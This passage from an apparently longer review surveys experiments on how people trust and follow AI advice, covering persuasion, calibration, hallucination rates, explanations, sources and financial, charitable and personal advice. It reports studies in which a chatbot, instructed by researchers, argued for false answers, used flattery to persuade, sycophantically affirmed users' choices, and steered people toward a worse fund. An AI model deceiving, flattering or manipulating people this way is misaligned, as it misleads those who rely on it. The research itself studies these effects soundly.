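Participants in the film experiments never learned that the AI was wrong, so they had no chance to adjust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust when they do learn of an AI's errors. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of these with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make false statements.

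In the first four conversations of the first experiment, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Participants who had learned the correct answer after each conversation changed their answer 95 per cent of the time if the adviser had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, without this feedback, the figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent, so the adviser's record made no difference.

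Those numbers are high partly because the fifth question was one on which the participant had felt very unsure. The third experiment was a harder test for the adviser. It dropped the half-right condition, and for the final conversation it used the question that each participant had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The adviser argued for the wrong answer, and this is how often people adopted it:

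| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance, and it does not show that people prefer a bad adviser. The gap between 67 and 21 per cent is far too large to be chance. But the participants in the 67 per cent gave up a correct answer that they had been sure of. Feedback had accurately taught them that the adviser was usually right, so trusting it was a sensible policy, but it failed in this case because the adviser was wrong.

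People needed feedback even though they had been very confident about their answers to the early questions and could have noticed that the adviser was wrong. They did notice to some extent. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them and they got no feedback, they accepted 81 per cent of its true claims and only 48 per cent of its false ones. But those whose adviser was always wrong were no more wary of it at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

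That caution was reasonable, because 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. When a chatbot contradicts someone whose confident answers are wrong that often, it is hard to tell from the disagreement which of them is mistaken.

The type of question also matters. Jones and colleagues cite older experiments in which people learned to discount bad human advisers without feedback, but those advisers gave numbers. A number can be obviously wrong, such as 1450 for the date of the US constitution, whereas an error is harder to spot when both possible answers are plausible. A chatbot can also explain away an implausible answer.

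Without feedback, people's trust started high and mostly stayed there. In a fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI adviser in their first conversation switched to its answer 83 per cent of the time. Trust this high had little room to grow, and it fell only when people learned of errors. Outside a laboratory, they often don't learn of them. Advice about diet or savings may take years to prove wrong, a failed job application has many possible causes, and people who ask about a quarrel with a sister aren't told the right answer afterwards.

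In Shaw and Nave's third study, half of the participants learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent among the others, but still followed it more often than not. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often than the others did, so they became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

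The study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money. People also did much better on the puzzle they had to solve without AI (64 per cent against 42), so some of the improvement must have come from trying harder. The other two sets of experiments allow a rough comparison. In the film experiments, people who were paid but got no feedback still declined far less often than they did without AI. Feedback without payment cut the success of the always-wrong adviser from 48 to 21 per cent in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. The tasks were very different and the payments were tiny, but it makes sense that information about an adviser's errors would help more than a financial reason to worry about them.

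### Human advisers, flattery and liking to think

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues replaced some of the AI advisers with people. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI, which was GPT-5 in this experiment, 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisers 65 per cent of the time. The human advisers were other participants who argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them, so the comparison doesn't show how the AI would fare against doctors or well-informed friends. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

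A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. In the final conversation, an AI that had been right every time persuaded 90 per cent of participants, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55 per cent. Humans with the same records persuaded 51 and 45 per cent. This may be because human advisers often defended correct answers badly, so that learning they had been right did little to improve participants' opinion of them. Humans made false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer (one claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity"), while the AI did so in about 5 per cent.

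Human advisers had more trouble than the AI defending false answers. They won over 33 per cent of participants when arguing for a false answer and 65 per cent when arguing for a true one. The AI won over 63 and 78 per cent respectively. A person's weak argument gave participants some warning that the answer was wrong. The AI's arguments gave less warning, and possibly none, since the difference between its two rates fell just short of statistical significance.

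To find out what made the AI persuasive, the researchers used another model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. After adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation, the odds that the AI would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered them. This is only a correlation, and flattery cannot be the main reason for the AI's success. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, although it flattered people in 8 per cent of comparable conversations, against 40 per cent for GPT-4.5. The flattery also differed from sycophancy, since the AI was trying to change the minds of the people it complimented. Shaw and Nave did not examine the chatbot's manner, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they did not test whether humanlike cues cause surrender.

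Some people resisted wrong answers better than others. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who scored higher on "need for cognition", roughly how much a person likes to think hard, were harder to persuade. The effect was small, at about four percentage points for each standard deviation. People who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability did better on those questions at the start but were no harder to talk out of their answers. Shaw and Nave also found that wrong advice did less damage to people who liked thinking and to those who did well on a short reasoning test. In their data, each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, as reported on a questionnaire, went with more than four times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it.

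### Was it a mistake to follow the AI?

The participants arguably had good reason to rely on the AI. Many people have found chatbots more knowledgeable than themselves on most subjects, and they could reasonably expect the same in an experiment.

This objection explains most of what happened in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That would follow only if the participants had known how often the advice was wrong. Nobody told them that, or even which model it came from, and by themselves they were right on only about a quarter of the questions. The experiments show that a fluent answer can make people feel sure of something false, but not that people were foolish to believe it.

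The objection also explains much of what Shaw and Nave found, and they write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their chatbot was right about half the time, while people working alone in the first study were right 45.8 per cent of the time. People with access to the chatbot averaged 51.3 per cent across correct and wrong advice, so they did better overall despite the wrong advice. In the third study, people with feedback and payment got 63.3 per cent right with the chatbot and 64.2 per cent without it. They had enough information to see that the chatbot was right only about half the time, and they lost almost nothing by using it, though their high confidence is harder to defend.

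The objection also fits the results that Jones and colleagues obtained without feedback, since those participants had no firm evidence against the adviser. It fails for the participants in the first experiment who got feedback. They saw the adviser proved wrong four times in a row, and 61 per cent of them still followed its advice on the fifth question. A belief in AI strong enough to survive four errors can't justify their choice, because they no longer held one. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow this adviser in a real situation, their average answer was 2.5 out of 7.

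The 61 per cent figure overstates the adviser's influence, because people who are very unsure of an answer may change it for no particular reason. The researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. When participants were confident in their answer and had seen the adviser fail, the 21 per cent who switched were too few to distinguish reliably from chance. The clearest evidence of unreasonable reliance in these experiments therefore comes from questions on which people had almost no opinion. Even then, they had good reason not to switch, because the adviser had been wrong four times out of four on two-choice questions, so its advice was, if anything, evidence for the answer they had already given.

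## How confident wording, explanations and warnings change reliance

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI's arguments gave participants little warning that an answer was false. Someone who does not know the answer has to judge a chatbot's reply by surface features, such as how confident it sounds, how long the explanation is and whether it cites sources. These features can expose errors only if they differ between right and wrong answers. After reviewing the research, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that right and wrong answers can be equally fluent and confident.

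### The gap between a model's confidence and its reader's

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probability it gave to the letter it chose, which often gives some indication of whether the answer is wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with the confidence that people infer from the text. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

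One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would put the right answer ahead half the time. The models' internal confidence did so about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, and people's estimates only about 59 or 60 per cent. The explanations therefore conveyed less than half of the models' advantage over guessing.

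People also thought too highly of the answers. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the others.

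The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent correctly. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident even if that expectation was sensible. The choice of questions less easily explains participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because that measure does not depend on how many answers were right.

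In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and also varied the length of the explanation. Participants' confidence followed the wording, although the researchers had assigned it without regard to how sure the model was. Longer explanations, with about a hundred extra words in the case of GPT-3.5, also made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with only a statement of confidence.

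Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation on part of the data, since no participant used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

Matched wording did not make the participants' answers more accurate. It helped them see which of the models' answers to doubt, but they had no better answers of their own. When they chose a different answer from a model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

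An adviser's expressions of doubt are more useful to people who can check its answers. In the earlier example, the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, a wrong answer costs £1,000, and a check, which catches half of all errors, is worth up to £50. If the adviser marks a fifth of its answers as unsure, and is right on 60 per cent of those and 97.5 per cent of the rest, a check is worth up to £200 on an unsure answer and £12.50 on any other. Someone who pays £20 per check can then check only the unsure answers and skip the other four-fifths.

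It is not clear why models write so confidently about answers they give a low probability. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, because developers tune models on people's choices between replies, and people tend to prefer long and detailed ones. Another possibility is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

### How often models guess

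A model can also avoid misleading people by declining to answer when it does not know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models do this with a factual test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

This measure is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 60 per cent does not mean that 60 per cent of its answers are wrong. Suppose that two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a rate of 60 per cent, it answers 24 of the remaining 40 questions wrongly and declines 16, so 29 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second has a rate of 5 per cent, it gives two wrong answers and declines 38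 questions, so about 3 per cent of its answers are wrong. Anyone who takes the answers at face value will be misled far more often by the first model, although both answer the same number of questions correctly.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, even if it could answer few of them correctly. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the firm's list was 1 per cent, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The firm's main index therefore adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals, much like the payment rule in the film experiments. Even the most accurate model on the September list, Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 67 per cent of the questions correctly, so how models handle the rest matters a good deal. It scored 43 on the index. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, it answered about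 24 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined about 9 per cent, a hallucination rate of about 73 per cent.

Models that decline to answer when they might be wrong also withhold correct answers, because they cannot reliably identify their own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (May 2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones to fewer than 38 right and about two wrong, with about 60 left unanswered. The paper also found that most frontier models rarely declined to answer.

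### Explanations

An explanation ought to help people catch errors, since they can check its reasoning. In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75 per cent of the cars. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or explanations, or both. This is how the plainest and richest versions compare:

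| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Made the right decision | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The last row can be calculated from the first two because participants had two options and saw the advice from the start. Their decision was right if they followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, so accuracy with the verdict alone was 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8, or 61.8 per cent. This calculation would not work with more than two options, since someone who overrides a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

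The richer version made people more accurate, but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. They followed right advice about 10 percentage points more often and wrong advice about 8 points more often. Someone who followed the AI on a random share *p* of the cars would be right on 0.25 + 0.5*p* of them, so following it more often is enough to raise accuracy. Participants followed the AI on 65 per cent of cars with the plain version and 74 per cent with the richer one. Random following at those rates would have raised accuracy by about 4.6 points, and the actual rise was 5.1.

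Participants in both groups would have scored higher, at 75 per cent, if they had always followed the AI. They were under-relying on it in the policy sense, and the richer version reduced this. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same increase in reliance would have made their decisions worse.

When the separate verdicts on a car agreed, seeing them raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 71 to 80 per cent and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5 to 25 per cent. Seeing the verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, and both verdicts came from the same model, GPT-5.1. Participants did not know this, and agreement between two assessments is normally a good sign, but they were mistaken to treat two outputs of one model as independent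 opinions.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources do more than explanations to help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and replies from a fictional chatbot, Theta, that was right half the time. The first three columns of figures below come from their results. The last is a calculation of how accurate people would be with a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, if they agreed with its right answers and its wrong answers at the same rates as they did with Theta's.

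| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy with Theta | Accuracy if the AI were 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

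Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, as in the used-car study. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. But on these figures, giving both sources and an explanation works better than giving sources alone once the AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, because people who see only sources reject too many right answers.

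Most participants (189 of 308) did not click on a single source link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people got the question right 37 per cent of the time if they clicked, compared with 24 per cent if they had links but did not click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Clicking also increased the time people spent on a question from about one minute to two.

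All of Theta's sources were real and relevant, so the study tested sources as a remedy under favorable conditions. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so links to irrelevant or invented pages could have the same effect. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might even increase trust in wrong answers.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. Contradictions like this made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but they still accepted them 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent.

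### Expressions of doubt and general warnings

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study using trivia questions, reports that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". In a more realistic test, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in it and less likely to agree with its answers.

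Doubtful wording helps people decide which answers to question if a model uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. But people in the Steyvers experiment also lost confidence when the researchers had assigned the doubtful wording arbitrarily. A model that hedges every answer would therefore make people more likely to reject good advice, and one that always writes "I am sure" would make them more likely to accept bad advice.

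General warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", have the same weakness to a greater degree, because they are identical on every answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one experiment, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. More specific information seems to work better, although the evidence is still limited. When researchers described the kinds of cases in which an AI tended to fail, people caught more of its errors in three domains.

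### Declining to answer and asking questions first

A model that sometimes declines to answer may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. Some participants were told that the AI gave advice only when this was likely to help, and it then replied "No advice available" on two of their first six decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

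Among participants who rated their own financial skills highly, 53 per cent switched if the AI had sometimes declined to give advice, compared with 38 per cent if it had always given it. Among the rest, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI declined at random, so its doing so gave no information about the quality of its advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, and that they get a rest when the AI occasionally declines.

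On the two decisions where the AI declined to advise one group, it recommended an alternative to the other group, even to people who had already made a good choice. Another possible explanation is that the self-rated experts in this second group became less receptive because the AI had contradicted them needlessly. The experiment also provides little evidence about over-reliance, because the advice was always sound. Each problem had two equally good options, so people lost nothing by refusing to switch from one to the other. For people who depend on advice, the more obvious drawback of abstention is that they get none, and Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which refusals on safety grounds frustrated users.

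People tend to prefer an assistant that asks questions before answering, but the questions can make them less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people evaluate an assistant's plans for everyday tasks such as buying a smart lock. Two out of three plans broke a stated requirement, such as by scheduling installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers.

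These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the plans, 55 seconds on average instead of 81, and accepted 52 per cent of the flawed plans unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They accepted more of the sound plans too, 76 per cent instead of 61, which was partly justified because those plans now fitted their preferences. But they were more likely to overlook flaws in the parts of a plan that the questions had covered, accepting 60 per cent of plans with a flaw there and 43 per cent of plans with a flaw elsewhere. Their general trust in the assistant, measured by questionnaire, did not change, so a survey of trust would not have shown the effect.

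### Making people check or think first

Some tools give people an easy way to check an answer. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people consulted a health chatbot that gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The researchers gave some participants a small warning icon, some a button they could click to verify the answer, and some a button they had to click before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

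Half of users skip an optional check. Making it compulsory avoids this but takes up everyone's time, even when the answer is right. The chatbot's information was always false in the experiment, so the results also don't show whether checking would have restored people's trust in a true answer or left them suspicious of it.

Asking the same chatbot to confirm its answer is a weak check. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people working with a chatbot whose replies contained planted errors. Some of the people who relied on it most hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still used the false information.

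An older remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing functions, on decisions about nutrition. One was to have people commit to their own answer first. The measures reduced over-reliance, but people had to work harder and liked them less. Liu and colleagues add that these measures risk causing under-reliance. This is plausible, because someone who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it against good advice.

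Committing to an answer first is also weak protection against an AI that argues against it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the participants first answered the questions on their own, but the AI still persuaded many of them to accept false answers.

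## Trials comparing what people say about AI advice with what they do

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people resist advice from machines or prefer it to advice from people. Experiments support both views, partly because some researchers asked participants which adviser they wanted, while others measured how much the advice changed participants' judgments.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

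Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and earned more if the forecasts were accurate. They could tie their earnings to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person, often themselves. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

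Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite when they asked people for numerical estimates. People gave the same advice more weight if they believed it came from an algorithm than if they believed it came from other people.

These results are compatible. Logg's participants did not learn how accurate the algorithm was, whereas Dietvorst's became averse to the model after seeing it make mistakes. Many people seem to think well of algorithms until they see them make errors. Similarly, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, trust in the chatbot started high and fell only with feedback. The alternative also matters, since algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, a choice closer to the one many of Dietvorst's participants faced.

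The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes a meta-analysis that offers another explanation. People rate AI advice as highly as human advice when they only evaluate it, but generally prefer a human adviser when they have to decide whether to follow the advice. If so, people should show a clear preference for human advisers in experiments where they act on advice with their own money at stake.

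Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 students answer a total of 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from a GPT model. The weight students gave the advice did not differ significantly whether Zhang called the adviser an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". A meta-analysis found that people are more open to AI advice when little is at stake, so a quiz may not be the best test of whether the label matters.

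### Investors who prefer human advice

Financial advice is a better test because many people say they don't trust AI with money. About 18 per cent of Americans use AI tools for financial guidance, but most trust human advisers more with major decisions, according to a Gallup survey described in *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* (Revell, 2026).

In three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, tested whether people's preferences for human or AI advice affect what they do. Antipov (2026), writing for the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports that most participants first said they would rather get financial advice from a person than from an AI. Participants then decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from a human or AI adviser chosen at random, and could change the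 amount. They could win or lose real money.

In all three experiments, AI advice moved people's decisions about as much as human advice did. One experiment also measured trust. People who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but they responded to the AI's recommendations no less than others did.

The preference for human advice may have been mild. Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, describe two experiments of the same kind, with 138 and 578 people. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), where 50 meant indifference, the average answer in the first experiment was 57. The average weight of advice was 0.43 and did not differ between the two kinds of adviser. At that weight, someone who planned to invest £100 and was advised to invest £200 would typically end up at £143.

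Participants with strong preferences did give more weight to their preferred kind of adviser. An abstract of the two experiments with the same main title, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports this result but concludes that preference and the use of advice are "independent of each other". That conclusion is too strong, because the results show that a slight preference for humans does not make people resist AI advice, but a strong one may do so to some extent.

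Musso and Kappes did not test how good the AI's investment advice was, so it is also unclear whether 0.43 reflects under-reliance or over-reliance. People often give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, and *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* attributes this partly to an egocentric bias, which makes people give their own opinions too much weight.

Participants in these experiments also could not choose their adviser, and dislike of AI probably matters most in that choice. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three paid experiments with 1,176 people, who received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often, but most chose the professional when they had a choice. Dislike of AI may therefore keep people from asking for its advice, but it seems to have much less effect once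 they have it. That makes dislike a weak defence when search engines show people AI answers they did not ask for.

Musso and Kappes suggest that people's dislike of AI has little to do with any particular piece of advice, and that people stop thinking about where a recommendation came from if it seems useful. Research on moral advice gives some support to this. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that people decided whether to defer to a language model by judging each response rather than the model's past performance. In a study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), people felt more positive about an AI's ethical advice once they had seen it.

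### Good and bad financial advice

An adviser that can influence sceptics can help or harm them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds. One was always the better choice because it was cheaper at the contribution level they had chosen, but it took some work to see which. The study had 3,700 participants, who earned more for choosing well (University of Bayreuth, 2026).

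A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential even when the researchers presented it as a bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund also influenced people's choices, but significantly less.

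Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that AI advice has helped investors. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) used trading records from a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Investors who adopted it shifted 7.6 percentage points from individual stocks to index funds. This reduced the expected return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those who had been least diversified.

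The study compares changes among investors who adopted the assistant at different times, which removes fixed differences between early and late adopters. It cannot fully rule out that people turned to the assistant when they had already decided to tidy up their portfolios. The investors had also chosen to use the assistant, so they probably distrusted AI less than many of Musso and Kappes's participants. Even so, the study covers decisions made with real money over a longer period, and it found a change for the better.

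### Donors who trusted the AI

In the investment experiments, AI advice influenced people's decisions even though they didn't trust it much. In an experiment on charitable giving, people trusted the AI more than human advisers, but there was no sign that it influenced their decisions.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. After exclusions, the experiment included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

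Participants who talked to the AI rated it as much more trustworthy than the others rated their human advisers. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 74 per cent of the time, if the ratings follow a normal distribution. They also found the AI more rational and its advice more convincing. This is how the conversations and donations compare:

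| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Adviser affirmed the participant's choice | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | – |

None of the differences in donations was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that the AI had no effect. People who talked to it gave £4.60 less on average than people who had no advice, and the reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. A fall of £10 would be a third of the average donation. The comparison between the AI and the human advisers is stronger evidence of no difference, because the researchers could account for what participants had intended to give before they talked to anyone.

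Those first intentions explained about two-thirds of the variation in the final donations. Participants may have wanted to stick to the amount they had just stated, which would make any adviser look less influential. The people without an adviser made only one decision.

Maier and colleagues think the AI failed to change donations because it adapted to the people it advised. When they asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the merits, would produce this pattern, and the AI affirmed people's choices far more often than human advisers did. It never challenged a choice outright, but human advisers did so in only 3 per cent of conversations.

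This explains well why the AI and the human advisers led to similar donations. The average suggestion was higher than the average donation in any group, so it is less clear why people with the AI did not give more than people without advice. The suggestions may have gone mainly to people who already meant to be generous, or people may have ignored them.

The donation experiment does not rule out an effect of trust on behaviour. An adviser that mostly endorses what someone already plans to do will not change the decision, however much that person trusts it. The chatbot in the fund experiment had instructions to promote one option, and it changed many people's choices. One fund was also objectively better, whereas nobody could prove to a participant that £40 was a better donation than £20. People have more reason to accept advice when they don't know the right answer than when they are deciding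 how generous to be.

The two groups of researchers also measured attitudes at different times. Musso and Kappes asked people about AI and human advisers in general, before they had received any advice, and many participants probably imagined a financial professional. Maier and colleagues asked about a particular adviser after the conversation, and their human advisers were strangers who had written about 65 words. So people can prefer human advisers in general and still trust a chatbot more than a stranger who advises them by chat. Neither answer was a good guide to how much the AI's advice would influence them.

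### The British trial of personal advice

All but one of the studies so far measured decisions people made during an experiment or a quiz. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked participants two to three weeks later what they had done. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, and about 95 per cent returned for the second session.

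Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a subject and answered some questions about it. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight of these were about the chosen subject and covered every combination of three settings:

- The model had either minimal safety instructions or detailed ones based on psychological therapies.
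- It gave either specific actions to take or general advice.
- It either had or did not have access to the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

In the ninth version, the control, people talked to the chatbot about their hobbies and interests.

At the second session, 75.6 per cent of the people in the eight advice conditions said that they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the control group. (The paper also gives rates by topic, of 73.0 per cent for health, 70.5 for relationships and 64.8 for careers. All three are below 75.6, so the two analyses must count participants differently.)

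The control group's result is a reason to treat the main figure with caution. Nearly three in five people said they had followed a chatbot's advice after a chat about hobbies, even though the chatbot had not been told to give any. Some of them may have wanted to give the researchers a helpful answer. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and add that people may misremember what they did. Random assignment makes the 16-point difference between the groups more informative than either figure alone, but people may also feel more pressure to say they acted on advice about a real problem than on a suggestion about gardening.

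The trial also did not measure what people would have done anyway, so 75.6 per cent cannot be the share of people whose behaviour the chatbot changed. A judge-advisor experiment measures this by recording each person's answer before they see the advice. In the trial, a person who already meant to see a doctor about a sore knee, and heard the same from the chatbot, could truthfully say that they had followed its advice. Such cases are unlikely to explain the whole figure, because people were somewhat more likely to report following advice that had surprised them.

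Giving the model access to personal information slightly raised the share of people who reported following its advice, from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The plausible range for this difference runs from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The other two settings made no reliable difference. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that personalisation matters more in ordinary use, where a chatbot may draw on tens or hundreds of earlier conversations. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

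People's intentions were a much better guide to what they later reported doing. Those who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were far more likely to say later that they had. In earlier work, Musso and Kappes also found that people's intention to take advice was a better predictor of whether they used it than their preference for one kind of adviser. Researchers who ask people only whether they trust AI may therefore miss what they could learn by asking about a specific piece of advice.

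### Following advice on serious problems

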